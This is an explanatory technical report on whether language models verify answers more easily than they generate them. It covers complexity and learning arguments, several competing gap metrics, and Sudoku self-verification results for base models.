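# When language models check answers more easily than they produce them

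## Why would checking an answer be easier than producing it?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It can write an answer to a problem, and it can also judge whether a proposed answer is right. A model that produces answers is called a generator, or solver, and a model or ordinary program that judges them is called a verifier. When one model does both, researchers call it self-verification. Many researchers have expected models to judge answers better than they produce them, as people often do. Many readers, for example, can follow a proof that they could never have found. If this is true of a model, its verdicts contain information that its answers did not use, and filtering the answers by the verdicts raises accuracy. The resulting change in accuracy is called the generation–verification gap, which is positive when checking helps but can also be zero or negative.

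The sign of that gap matters because a model that judges its own answers well can withhold the wrong ones, or write many answers and return the one it rates highest. It can also train on its own output by generating answers, keeping those it accepts (a form of rejection sampling), and continuing training on them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is attractive because human labels are expensive and a frontier model has no stronger model to label its answers. But training on unfiltered output can make a model worse, so the method depends on the filter. A verifier that rejects too many correct answers can even make the system perform worse than if it had kept its first attempt.

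### A small example

Here is a 4-by-4 Sudoku that Song and colleagues put in their prompts as a worked example, with its solution. Every row, every column and every 2-by-2 block must contain each digit from 1 to 4 exactly once.

```
Puzzle          Solution
_ 3 | 2 1       4 3 | 2 1
_ _ | 3 _       1 2 | 3 4
----+----       ----+----
_ 4 | _ _       3 4 | 1 2
2 1 | _ _       2 1 | 4 3
```

Solving starts wherever the clues force a digit. The top row lacks only a 4. Once the 4 is in place, the top left block still needs a 1 and a 2, and since the second column already has a 1, the 2 goes in that column. Each digit depends on earlier ones, so an early mistake leads to more mistakes across the grid.

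The checker confirms that the seven clues are unchanged and that each of the twelve groups (four rows, four columns, four blocks) holds four different digits. The checker can do these checks in any order because none depends on the outcome of another. A single repeated digit is enough to reject the grid. For example, swapping the last two digits of the bottom row would put two 3s in the third column. Accepting the grid takes all nineteen checks, which is more than the nine digits the solver had to place. Checking is still easier at this size because the checker never has to work out what to do next.

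### What the model does in each role

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

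A model generating an answer cannot delete a token it has already written. But it can write out reasoning before the final answer, called a chain of thought, and find and correct mistakes there.

The same network can act as a verifier if we change only its prompt, giving it the problem, a complete answer and an instruction to judge that answer. The verifier has the whole answer from the start, whereas the generator wrote the earlier parts before the later ones existed. The verdict usually takes one of three forms, which Song and colleagues compare.

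The check that takes the least compute uses a probability as its score and involves no written reasoning. The model is prompted for one word, "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is the probability of "Correct" divided by the combined probability of both words. If the model puts 0.6 on "Correct", 0.2 on "Incorrect" and the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.75.

Alternatively, the model writes a short justification and then either a score from 1 to 10 or the word "correct" or "incorrect". With scores, the experimenter picks a cut-off, say 8, and keeps the answers that reach it. Writing a justification uses more tokens, but it lets the model check the answer line by line.

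In a tournament, the model compares two answers to the same problem instead of grading each one separately. The answer it picks as better goes on to the next round. Picking a winner from 32 answers takes five rounds and 31 comparisons. A tournament always produces a winner, so it can't reject every answer, even when all 32 are wrong.

A verdict of any form can be wrong in two ways. Accepting a wrong answer is a false positive, and rejecting a correct one is a false negative. A sound verifier is a program that makes neither error. A sound verifier for Sudoku takes only a few lines of code, and experimenters use such programs to grade both the model's answers and its verdicts.

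### The argument from computational complexity

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows as the input grows. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers each have a certificate, a string of polynomial length that an algorithm can use to confirm the answer in polynomial time. One example is "Does this Sudoku grid have a solution?", where the certificate is the filled grid.

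Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that solves the problem needs no certificate. No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists believe that some are not, and that no polynomial-time algorithm finds certificates for the hardest problems in NP.

Sudoku shows how checking an answer can take less work than finding it. Checking every group means reading 48 cells in a 4-by-4 grid (twelve groups of four) and 243 in a 9-by-9 grid (27 groups of nine). The number of ways to fill the blanks rises from 4⁹, or 262,144, for the puzzle above to 9⁵¹, a number with 49 digits, for a 9-by-9 puzzle with 51 blanks. Solvers don't try every filling, and a decent program finishes a 9-by-9 puzzle almost at once. But when grids can be any size, the time taken by every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the worst cases. Song and colleagues class generalized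 Sudoku as NP-hard to solve (at least as hard as anything in NP) and as a problem in P to check.

For problems in NP, nobody has proved that generating a solution is harder than checking one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) overstates the case when it says that generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one for many problems. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is more careful about a related problem, saying that it has a gap between generating and checking unless P = NP.

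Even if P and NP do differ, that would not by itself show that a particular model can check a particular puzzle more easily than it can solve it. The definitions concern how the work required for the worst instances grows as instances get larger without limit, and a problem of one fixed size has no such growth. The test set of Song and colleagues holds 288 puzzles, all 4-by-4, and a program could store the 288 solutions and look them up. The theory also assumes a machine that carries out every step without error. A language model can make errors, so even a check of polynomial length can be too long for it to complete reliably.

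The answer must also serve as its own certificate, as a filled grid does. If the task is to factor 391, one multiplication confirms the answer 17 × 23, without a search for the factors. But checking that 17 × 23 is 391 takes the same multiplication as computing it, so the check saves no work. NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers, and nobody knows a short certificate, in general, for the claim that a large grid has no solution.

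### The argument from learning

Another argument is that checking is easier to learn. A verdict is a choice between two labels, while an answer is a sequence of tokens, each chosen from the model's full vocabulary (about 152,000 tokens in the Qwen 3 models that Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned). Errors also accumulate over the sequence. If a solution takes 50 steps, each step is right 98% of the time independently of the others, and one slip ruins the result, then the solution is right only 36% of the time. Davidson and colleagues connect this with a standard point in statistical learning theory, that learning the boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

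Razin and colleagues proved a version of the claim for one kind of verifier, which scores an answer by how far training has raised its probability. The score is β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π_ref is normally the model before this training and β is a positive constant. Raising a correct answer's score also raises the probability of writing it, but the proof shows that the model can learn to verify answers while remaining poor at generating them. Every correct answer can outscore every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the original model finds a correct answer once in a trillion tries and the factor is 10, the trained model may still need a hundred billion tries, even though it ranks answers perfectly. Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every vertex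 exactly once. A small model learned to prefer the true cycle to a false one in 99% of test pairs but never generated a correct cycle.

That result leaves open whether the generator was infeasible or just unnecessary. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) describe cases where it is infeasible. Their learner sees random members of an unknown set, such as valid Python programs, and must build a sampler that draws almost evenly from the whole set. Assuming that a certain kind of digital signature is secure, they prove that for some families of sets, an efficient algorithm can learn to classify items as members or non-members, but no efficient algorithm can learn to sample. The intuition is that anyone with the public key can check a signature, but seeing many genuine signatures doesn't enable a forger to make a new one.

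Checking can also be harder than producing. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Kalavasis and colleagues construct a second family for which learning to sample is efficient but online learning is not. Online learning is a demanding form of classification in which an adversary picks the examples. Both families are artificial, so they show that either task can be easier, but not which is easier for trivia or school mathematics.

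The learning argument's weak point seems to be its assumption that a short output takes little work. The question "Does White win from this chess position with best play?" has two possible answers, but finding the right one can take as much analysis as playing the position well. Comparing scores can also mislead, because random guessing gets about half of all two-label questions right. A verifier with 60% accuracy may therefore be less capable than a generator with 30%.

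### The objection from retrieval

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) rejects the argument from complexity theory that verification is easier than generation. According to the paper, researchers who are optimistic about self-criticism largely take this argument for granted. But complexity theory counts the steps of an algorithm. If a language model works by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles its training data, then it does not run the algorithm and the number of steps is irrelevant. Its performance depends instead on how much similar text the training data contained. There is no reason to expect that data to contain more written-out verdicts on wrong Sudoku grids than solved Sudokus, and it probably contains fewer.

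Song and colleagues also appeal to exposure, though not to retrieval, to try to explain why most of their models gained nothing from checking Sudokus. They suggest that pretraining probably included worked examples of checking mathematics but not of checking Sudokus. They admit that this explanation is largely after the fact.

Stechly and colleagues state the objection conditionally, and its force depends on whether the condition holds. A model that writes out a chain of thought goes through something like the steps of a procedure, so the number of steps matters again, because the model can make a mistake at each one. The learning argument also still applies, since a system with an imperfect store of text may well recognize a phrase that it cannot reproduce. The objection implies that complexity is a poor guide to where checking will succeed, not that checking must fail.

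One can at least test the retrieval view by rewriting a task in unfamiliar words without changing its structure. The number of steps stays the same, so a system that follows a procedure should do about as well as before, while a system that retrieves should do worse. Stechly and colleagues included such a pair among their tasks: Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, and a version with obfuscated names.

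### Three kinds of gap

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "gap" for different things. Davidson and colleagues distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic gaps by what the verifier judges, how cleanly researchers can measure the outcome, and how far they can trace the ability to particular training data.

A computational gap concerns solutions that somebody has to work out, such as a filled grid, a plan or a proof. The complexity argument applies to this kind of gap. Such solutions are clearly right or wrong, but a model's ability seems to draw on a large, scattered set of training examples.

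A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it, which psychologists have long studied in human memory. "What is the capital of France?" tests recall, and "Is Paris the capital of France?" tests recognition. Both take almost no computation, so the complexity argument doesn't apply and only the learning argument remains. Answers are again clearly right or wrong, and an experimenter can trace a fact to the sentences the model learned it from.

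An aesthetic gap appears when a model prefers a stronger model's writing to its own but cannot match it. We have no agreed truth to check that preference against. The discussion below covers only computational and factual gaps.

Checking can fail for different reasons in these cases. A verifier may lack the knowledge to judge a factual claim, and careful reading will not supply it. With a grid or a plan, the prompt contains everything the verifier needs, but the check may take many steps, and the model may carry them out badly. A separate check may also add little if the model already tested and revised the answer in its chain of thought. This could happen with reasoning models, which developers train further by reinforcement learning to reason at length. To keep the effects of later training out of their measurements, Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on base models, which have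 only been pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text.

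## How is the difference between producing and checking measured?

Researchers measure how much checking helps in several ways, and these measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose, for example, that model A answers 40% of problems correctly. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Model B answers 90% of problems correctly, and it accepts 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. For now, this example assumes that each model's rates are the same for every problem. Real models' rates vary, which causes several of the difficulties discussed below.

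### Accuracy before and after filtering

Out of 100 answers by model A, 40 are correct and 60 are wrong. The model accepts 36 of the correct answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 36 out of 54, or 67%. Out of 1,000 answers by model B, it accepts 855 correct ones and 60 wrong ones, so its precision is 93%.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the generator's accuracy from the precision and call the result verifier gain:

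precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

verifier gain = precision − p

Here p is the generator's accuracy, t is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false positive rate). Model A gains 27 points and model B gains 3.

The formula is easier to read in odds. Among all answers, the odds of a correct one are p to 1 − p, and filtering multiplies these odds by t/f. Model A starts at odds of 2 to 3, and its t/f of 3 raises them to 2 to 1 among accepted answers. Verifier gain depends on t and f only through their ratio, so it doesn't reflect how many correct answers the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepted 3% of model A's correct answers and 1% of its wrong ones would also gain 27 points, but model A would need about 56 attempts for each accepted answer instead of about two.

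Verifier gain is meant to predict the benefit of rejection sampling, in which the model keeps answering until the verifier accepts. A real system has to limit the number of attempts. If model A gets three attempts and returns the last answer when it rejects all three, which happens about a tenth of the time, its accuracy is 61%, compared with 67% with unlimited attempts.

Lu and colleagues tested the prediction with 12 fairly small models, the three smallest from each of four families. They paired every model as solver with every model as verifier, for 144 pairs. The solver had up to ten attempts per problem, and if the verifier accepted none of them, the last attempt counted. Averaged across datasets, the actual improvement rose with verifier gain, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. Comparing pairs by verifier gain therefore takes little compute,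 since it needs one round of verdicts and no resampling. But in only 12 of the 144 pairs did a model check its own answers. The correlation also shows only that verifier gain ranks the pairs roughly correctly, since it would be just as high if every actual improvement were half the predicted one.

The generation–verification gap of Song and colleagues covers more kinds of verdict. A function w turns the verifier's score s into a weight, and each answer's probability changes in proportion to its weight:

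π_w(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · w(s(x, y))

gap = accuracy under π_w − accuracy under π

For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, w is 1 or 0. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each problem, collected one verdict on each answer, and kept the answers whose score reached a cut-off. On models A and B, this gap equals verifier gain because all the problems are alike. The two can differ on real problems because Song and colleagues filter each problem's answers separately and then average over problems, while Lu and colleagues pool the answers to all problems before computing precision.

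The cut-off for keeping answers can be a fixed score for all problems or a fixed share of the answers to each problem, and this choice can change the sign of the result. With the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Song and colleagues found a gap of +3.4 points when they kept the top fifth of each problem's answers by probability score. With a fixed cut-off of 0.8 on the same kind of score, the gap was −6.6 points. They report results at the cut-offs that worked best, which slightly overstates the verifier's performance, although the best cut-offs were the same for most of their models.

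### The opposite use of the same term

Another measure starts from coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is the best result that selection could achieve, and a perfect verifier would reach it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as coverage minus the share of problems on which the chosen answer is correct.

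Song and colleagues and Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation–verification gap" in opposite senses. For Song and colleagues, a large gap is desirable because it means that filtering raises accuracy a lot. For Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a large gap means that the model wrote correct answers but the selection method failed to pick them. Better verification therefore widens the first gap and shrinks the second. This report uses "generation–verification gap" only in Song and colleagues' sense and calls the other quantity the coverage–selection gap.

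For a single set of samples, the two quantities add up to the room for improvement:

coverage − generator accuracy = (selected accuracy − generator accuracy) + (coverage − selected accuracy)

In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen give an example with Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The first answer was correct on 42.9% of questions, and at least one of 100 answers was correct on 82.8%. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, was correct on 45.5%. Voting therefore gained 2.6 points over the first answer and left a coverage–selection gap of 37.3 points. A gap of that size in the sense of Song and colleagues would instead mean that checking nearly doubles the model's accuracy.

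The 37.3 points don't measure the model's judgement, since majority voting involves no verdicts. Coverage also counts lucky guesses. With four options per question, 100 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one. On the same questions, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a coverage of 95.2%, higher than the 70B model's, but its accuracy with majority voting was only 30.7%. The smaller model probably covers more questions because its guesses are more scattered, and a verifier couldn't find knowledge in them that the model never had.

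Weaver is also the name of the method that Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose for closing the coverage–selection gap. It combines the verdicts of many other models, 33 in one comparison, some prompted as judges and some trained to score answers. Weaver converts each score to accept or reject and drops verifiers that accept too much or too little to be informative. It then has to work out how far to trust the rest without knowing which answers are correct. It does this from how often pairs of verifiers agree. If two verifiers' verdicts are independent once we fix whether the answer is correct, they accept the same answer with probability

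p·t₁·t₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂

where the subscripts mark the two verifiers. Many pairs give many such equations, and solving them approximately yields each verifier's t and f. The value of p comes from a small labeled sample, 1% of the data. Bayes' rule then gives each answer a probability of being correct, and Weaver picks the highest. On GPQA Diamond Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1%, which would cut the gap of 37.3 points to 10.7. The independence assumption is doubtful, since models trained on similar text probably share some mistakes. More to the point here, a committee of other models says little about whether a model can judge its own answers.

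Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, measures how well a model selects among its own answers. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each of 86 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition with integer answers. It produced at least one correct answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but picked a correct one on only 36 (41.9%). Jain also reports that selection recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was correct about 35% of the time. Self-selection therefore gained about 7 percentage points over a single attempt and fell about 13 points short of perfect selection.

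The coverage–selection gap depends heavily on the number of samples, k, so readers can't interpret a reported gap without knowing k. Suppose model A picks at random among the answers it accepts, or among all of them if it accepts none. Its gap is about 10 points with two samples and 32 with eight, though its judgement is the same.

### Grading the verdicts alone

Verification accuracy, the share of a verifier's verdicts that are right, can be a poor guide to how much checking helps. It equals p·t + (1 − p)·(1 − f), which comes to 78% for model A and about 90% for model B. Yet model A gains 27 points from checking and model B gains only 3. Nine out of ten of the answers model B judges are correct, and a lenient verifier is right about nearly all of those. If model B accepted every answer, its verification accuracy would rise from 89.5% to 90% and its gain would fall to zero. Lu and colleagues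 likewise conclude from their experiments that verification accuracy alone does not reliably predict how much a verifier improves a solver.

Davidson and colleagues correct for this. Their main interest is a user who proposes an answer and asks whether it is right, so they let the share of wrong proposals, α, vary independently of the model's own error rate. They compute weighted verification accuracy V, and then subtract what a verifier would score by always giving the more likely verdict:

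V = (1 − α)·t + α·(1 − f)

V′ = V − max(α, 1 − α)

If one proposal in ten is wrong, a verifier must score above 90% to be useful. Davidson and colleagues use equal numbers of correct and wrong proposals (α = 0.5) in their experiments. V is then called balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, and guessing scores 50%. If models A and B each kept their acceptance rates on this even mix, their balanced accuracies would be 80% and 67.5%, so model A would now be the better judge.

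Davidson and colleagues plot generation accuracy and balanced verification accuracy together and shade the region between them as the gap. The plot shows clearly which ability develops earlier in training. The distance between the curves is harder to interpret, because guessing raises verification accuracy but not generation accuracy. For model B, the difference would be −22.5 points, even though filtering helps the model.

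They also define a version for the model's own answers, which sets α to the model's error rate and subtracts generation accuracy from verification accuracy. The difference is +38 points for model A and −0.5 for model B. This version also needs careful interpretation when a generator is wrong more often than right. If model A rejected every answer, its verification accuracy would be 60% and the difference would be +20 points, even though it couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

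The table collects the results. All rows except the last two are for a single answer or for unlimited attempts.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator accuracy | 40% | 90% |
| Precision of accepted answers | 66.7% | 93.4% |
| Verifier gain (here also the generation–verification gap) | +26.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Relative gap (explained below) | 44% | 34% |
| Verification accuracy on own answers | 78% | 89.5% |
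| The same, corrected for guessing | +18 points | −0.5 points |
| Balanced verification accuracy | 80% | 67.5% |
| Coverage with 8 samples | 98.3% | 100% |
| Coverage–selection gap with 8 samples | 31.8 points | 6.6 points |

Model B's −0.5 is consistent with its gain of 3.4 points because the two figures apply to different situations. Out of 1,000 answers, the model rejects 45 correct ones and 40 wrong ones, which is slightly worse than accepting everything if rejection is final. When the model can try again, a rejected correct answer only requires another attempt.

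### Easy problems and hard problems

The examples so far treat all problems as equally hard. Suppose instead that a test has two problems, and a model always solves problem 1 and never solves problem 2. When checking, it accepts every answer to problem 1 and rejects every answer to problem 2. Its accuracy is 50%, and every answer it accepts is correct, so pooled precision is 100% and verifier gain is 50 points. But resampling can't improve its accuracy, because it already solves problem 1 every time and will never produce a correct answer to problem 2.

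Lu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the solver has some chance of answering correctly. They then state that accuracy approaches the verifier's precision with unlimited resampling, but their assumption isn't enough to guarantee that. Suppose a model answers problem 1 correctly 99% of the time and problem 2 correctly 1% of the time. When checking, it accepts all answers to problem 1 and a random 1% of answers to problem 2. Pooled precision is 98% and verifier gain is 48 points. But the accepted answers to problem 2 are still correct only 1% of the time, so accuracy across the two problems stays at 50% however long the model resamples.

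The discrepancy comes from the weighting. Write aᵢ for the share of answers to problem i that the verifier accepts, and n for the number of problems:

pooled precision = Σ pᵢtᵢ / Σ aᵢ

accuracy after unlimited resampling = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢtᵢ / aᵢ)

Pooling gives more weight to problems with many accepted answers, which are usually the easy ones, while a user who wants every problem solved cares about each equally. The two formulas agree if the verifier accepts the same share of answers on every problem. Pooling can also understate the improvement from resampling. If a model is right 10% of the time on one problem and judges its answers perfectly, and is right 50% of the time on another and accepts every answer, verifier gain is 25 points but resampling gains 45. So verifier gain isn't a strict upper bound on the improvement, although Lu and colleagues describe it as one.

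Filtering each problem separately avoids this error, as long as some answers to each problem pass the filter. If Song and colleagues kept the top fifth of answers to each of the two problems in the first example, the gap would correctly be zero. With a fixed cut-off, no answers to problem 2 would pass, so the formula would have no accuracy to average for that problem. The experimenter would then need a rule for handling it, such as keeping its original accuracy, and the choice of rule would affect the gap.

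A verifier that can only identify which problems are hard is still useful for abstention, where the model withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. In the two-problem test, the user would see only correct answers, and pooled precision accurately measures that benefit. But selection requires the verifier to tell a correct answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, show that standard measures of confidence can miss this distinction entirely. They imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. Its confidence is always 0.95 when the question is easy and 0.05 when it is hard, whichever answer it has given. These scores are perfectly calibrated because they match the model's accuracy on each kind of question. But all answers to the same question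 get the same score, so the scores can't be used to choose among them.

Their alternative is within-question discrimination. Take every pair made up of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, and count how often the correct one has the higher score:

WQD = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

When the verdicts are only accept or reject, many pairs tie. If a tie counts as half, the measure for a single question equals balanced accuracy on that question, so model A would score 80% and model B 67.5%. Questions with a near-even mix of correct and incorrect answers count most in the total because they supply the most pairs. With 30 answers per question, as in the experiment, a question with 15 correct answers supplies 225 pairs, one with 29 supplies 29, and one with 30 supplies none.

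Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways of getting a confidence score from a model, using the scores to weight answers in a majority vote. Asking the model to output 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error, but the vote needed only 10% fewer samples than an unweighted vote to reach the same accuracy. Using the probability of the token "1" gave the highest within-question discrimination, 62.3%, and needed 46% fewer samples. The methods ranked in the same order by discrimination as by reduction in samples. This ranking rests on only four averages, but it fits the argument, and the results suggest that a model can select answers usefully with a score only modestly better than chance.

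### Dividing by the room left for improvement

A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point from checking, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each problem they divide the gain by the generator's error rate on that problem, and then they average over problems:

relative gap = average over problems of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

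The relative gap is calculated by dividing the gain on each problem by its error rate, then averaging the results. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 100% on one problem and leaves it at 10% on another. The values for the two problems are 100% and 0%, so the relative gap is 50%. Dividing the average gain (5 points) by the average error rate (50%) would give only 10%. The relative gap therefore gives a lot of weight to the last few errors on problems the model nearly always solves.

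The relative gap gives the same weight to harm on those problems. If filtering lowers accuracy on one problem from 90% to 80% and raises it on another from 10% to 30%, average accuracy goes up by 5 points but the relative gap is −39%. The signs also differ in Song and colleagues' Sudoku results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, where the gap is +0.04 points and the relative gap is −0.61%. For Llama-3 70B, both are negative, at −0.84 points and −36%. A few puzzles can make the relative gap that large. If 127 of 128 answers to one puzzle were correct and the filter kept only the wrong one, the relative gap on that puzzle would be −12,700%, enough to lower the average over all 288 puzzles by 44 percentage points.

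The published figures also seem to mix two calculations. For Qwen-2 7B on GSM8K, which has an accuracy of 76.42%, written scores from 1 to 10 gave a gap of 1.97 points and a relative gap of 13.73%. The ratio of the averages would be 8.4%, so the published 13.73% is consistent with the definition. Probability scores on the same model gave a gap of 4.69 points and a relative gap of 19.89%, which is the ratio of the averages (4.69 divided by the error rate of 23.58%). The probability-score figures for the other Qwen models and for the Llama-2 and Yi models also match the ratio of the averages, to within rounding. Those for Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are close but don't match. For Llama-3 70B, the ratio would be 19.6%, but the published figure is 18.08%. Relative gaps from written scores therefore can't be safely compared with those from probability scores.

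### The base rate and the supply of wrong answers

The gain from a verifier depends on the generator's accuracy, even if the verifier's acceptance rates stay constant. Model A's verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With those rates, the gain is 15 points if the generator is right 10% of the time, peaks at about 27 points near an accuracy of 37%, and drops to 6 points at 90%. Model B has the worse verifier, but even with model A's it would gain only 6 points instead of 3. Model A would gain 11 points instead of 27 with model B's verifier.

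This complicates comparisons between weak and strong generators. Song and colleagues found that, for a given verifier, the gap shrank as the generator got stronger, and they suggest this is because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. That is plausible, but once the generator is past the peak, the gap would shrink even if its errors were just as easy to detect.

The source of the wrong answers affects how easy they are to detect. Davidson and colleagues point out that if the question is what the capital of France is, a verifier can reject "Banana" far more easily than "London". An experimenter who supplies the wrong answers therefore decides how hard the test is. Suppose model A accepted only 5% of the wrong answers an experimenter had written, but 30% of its own. Its balanced accuracy would be 92.5% with the experimenter's wrong answers and 80% with its own. Anyone who used the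 5% to predict the model's precision on its own answers would expect 92%, when the true figure was 67%. A model's own errors are often the wrong answers it finds most plausible, so a measure of self-verification should use them.

Formatting can also affect the measured gap. Song and colleagues limited answers on GSM8K to 512 tokens. When they asked for written verdicts, they told the verifier to mark an answer as wrong if it lacked the phrase that introduces the final result. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from spotting unfinished answers rather than checking the mathematics. Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and discarded every output without a final answer in the required box before verification. This removes many of these easy rejections and raises the generator's measured accuracy.

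## Why are Sudoku and logic puzzles easier to check than to solve?

A checker often has several chances to catch a single mistake in a Sudoku grid, while a solver may not notice it until many moves later. The puzzle below comes from the prompt Song and colleagues use to show models how to check an answer. The proposed answer is wrong.

```
Puzzle          Proposed answer
_ 3 | _ _       4 3 | 1 2
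2 1 | _ _       2 1 | 3 1
----+----       ----+----
_ _ | _ 1       3 4 | 2 1
1 _ | 4 3       1 2 | 4 3
```

The answer keeps all seven clues, so the checker moves on to the twelve groups. The second row, the last column and the top right block each contain two 1s. The other nine groups are fine. All three failures come from the last cell in the second row, which should hold a 4.

A single wrong digit in an otherwise correct grid always breaks three groups (its row, column and box). Other errors can break fewer, but no finished grid breaks exactly one. Suppose only one row had a repeat. The four valid columns would contain each digit four times in total, and the three valid rows would contain each digit three times. That leaves one of each digit for the last row, so it can't have a repeat. A checker therefore has at least two chances to catch any finished grid that breaks the rules.

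Suppose someone solving the same puzzle writes a 2 in the second cell of the third row. The 2 doesn't repeat a digit in its row, column or block. But the cell below it is the only blank in the bottom row, which already has a 1, a 3 and a 4. That cell needs a 2, and the column now has one, so no digit fits. The solver has to notice this contradiction and then work out which earlier digit caused it. In a 9-by-9 puzzle, the solver may make dozens of moves between the mistake and the contradiction.

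The misplaced 2 also shows that the easy check works only on a finished grid. The move breaks no rule, so a checker can reject it only by looking ahead, which is part of solving. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a program grades single moves in 4-by-4 Sudokus by comparing them with the puzzle's unique solution.

Logic puzzles about who lives in which house are also easier to check than to solve. A checker with a complete table of houses and occupants can test it against the clues one by one. A single claim, such as "the baker lives in the third house", may be much harder to refute. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) defines the verification cost of a false claim as the smallest number of clues that together rule it out. In its hardest puzzles that number is 4, 8, 12 or 16. A checker who sees only the claim has to find those clues and combine them.

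### How slips add up over a check

A language model can get each local test wrong. Suppose it checks n valid groups, and each check raises a false alarm with probability a, independently of the others. A correct grid passes only if no check raises one:

P(accept a correct grid) = (1 − a)ⁿ

If the model wrongly flags 2% of valid groups, it accepts 78% of correct grids with twelve groups, but only 7% if it wrongly flags 20%. A 9-by-9 grid has 27 groups, so even at the 2% rate the model accepts only 58% of correct grids.

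For a wrong grid that breaks b groups, let m be the probability that the model overlooks the repeat in a broken group. The model accepts the grid if it overlooks all b repeats and raises no false alarm elsewhere:

P(accept a wrong grid) = mᵇ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵇ

If the model overlooks 30% of repeats, it overlooks all three in the example above only 2.7% of the time. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the factor by which filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct:

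((1 − a) / m)ᵇ

The accuracy of accepted answers doesn't depend on the number of groups, so false alarms reduce it surprisingly little. Their main effect is to increase the number of attempts needed. For example, suppose a generator is right 10% of the time, its wrong grids each have repeats in three groups, and the verifier misses 30% of repeats. With a false alarm rate of 2%, 79% of accepted grids are correct and the model needs about 10 attempts for each acceptance. With a rate of 20%, 68% are correct, but each acceptance takes about 99 attempts.

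Filtering becomes useless as m approaches 1 − a, where the model flags a broken group no more often than a valid one. The independence assumption also matters, because if the model misreads the wrong 1 as a 4 throughout the check, it will accept all three broken groups. Checking three groups then gives it little more than one chance to detect the error.

### Sudoku with base models

Song and colleagues tested this on their 288 puzzles. The models wrote out their reasoning both when solving and when checking, and the prompts contained worked examples of each. The table gives the results for the Qwen-2 family and for large models from other families. The last column is the sum of the original accuracy and the generation–verification gap.

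| Base model | Accuracy | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66% | 0.57% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.66% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09% | 2.02% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82% | 25.81% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.02% | 3.25% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.86% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63% | 0.79% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68% | 7.18% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.48% | 2.73% |

Filtering gave the three smaller Qwen-2 models essentially no improvement, although their accuracy started near zero, so they had room to improve. It nearly tripled the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model. Song and colleagues conclude that only the largest models improve, but size alone was not enough, since filtering halved the accuracy of Llama-3 70B and eliminated all of Llama-2 70B's correct answers.

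Skill at solving doesn't explain the pattern either. Qwen-2 7B solved slightly more puzzles than Llama-3.1 70B, yet only the Llama model could pick out its correct grids. By the odds formula, filtering multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4.5 for Llama-3.1 70B and 3.6 for Qwen-2 72B, though these figures are rough because the published accuracies are averages over puzzles. The Llama model gained fewer percentage points than Qwen-2 72B mainly because so few of its answers were correct to begin with.

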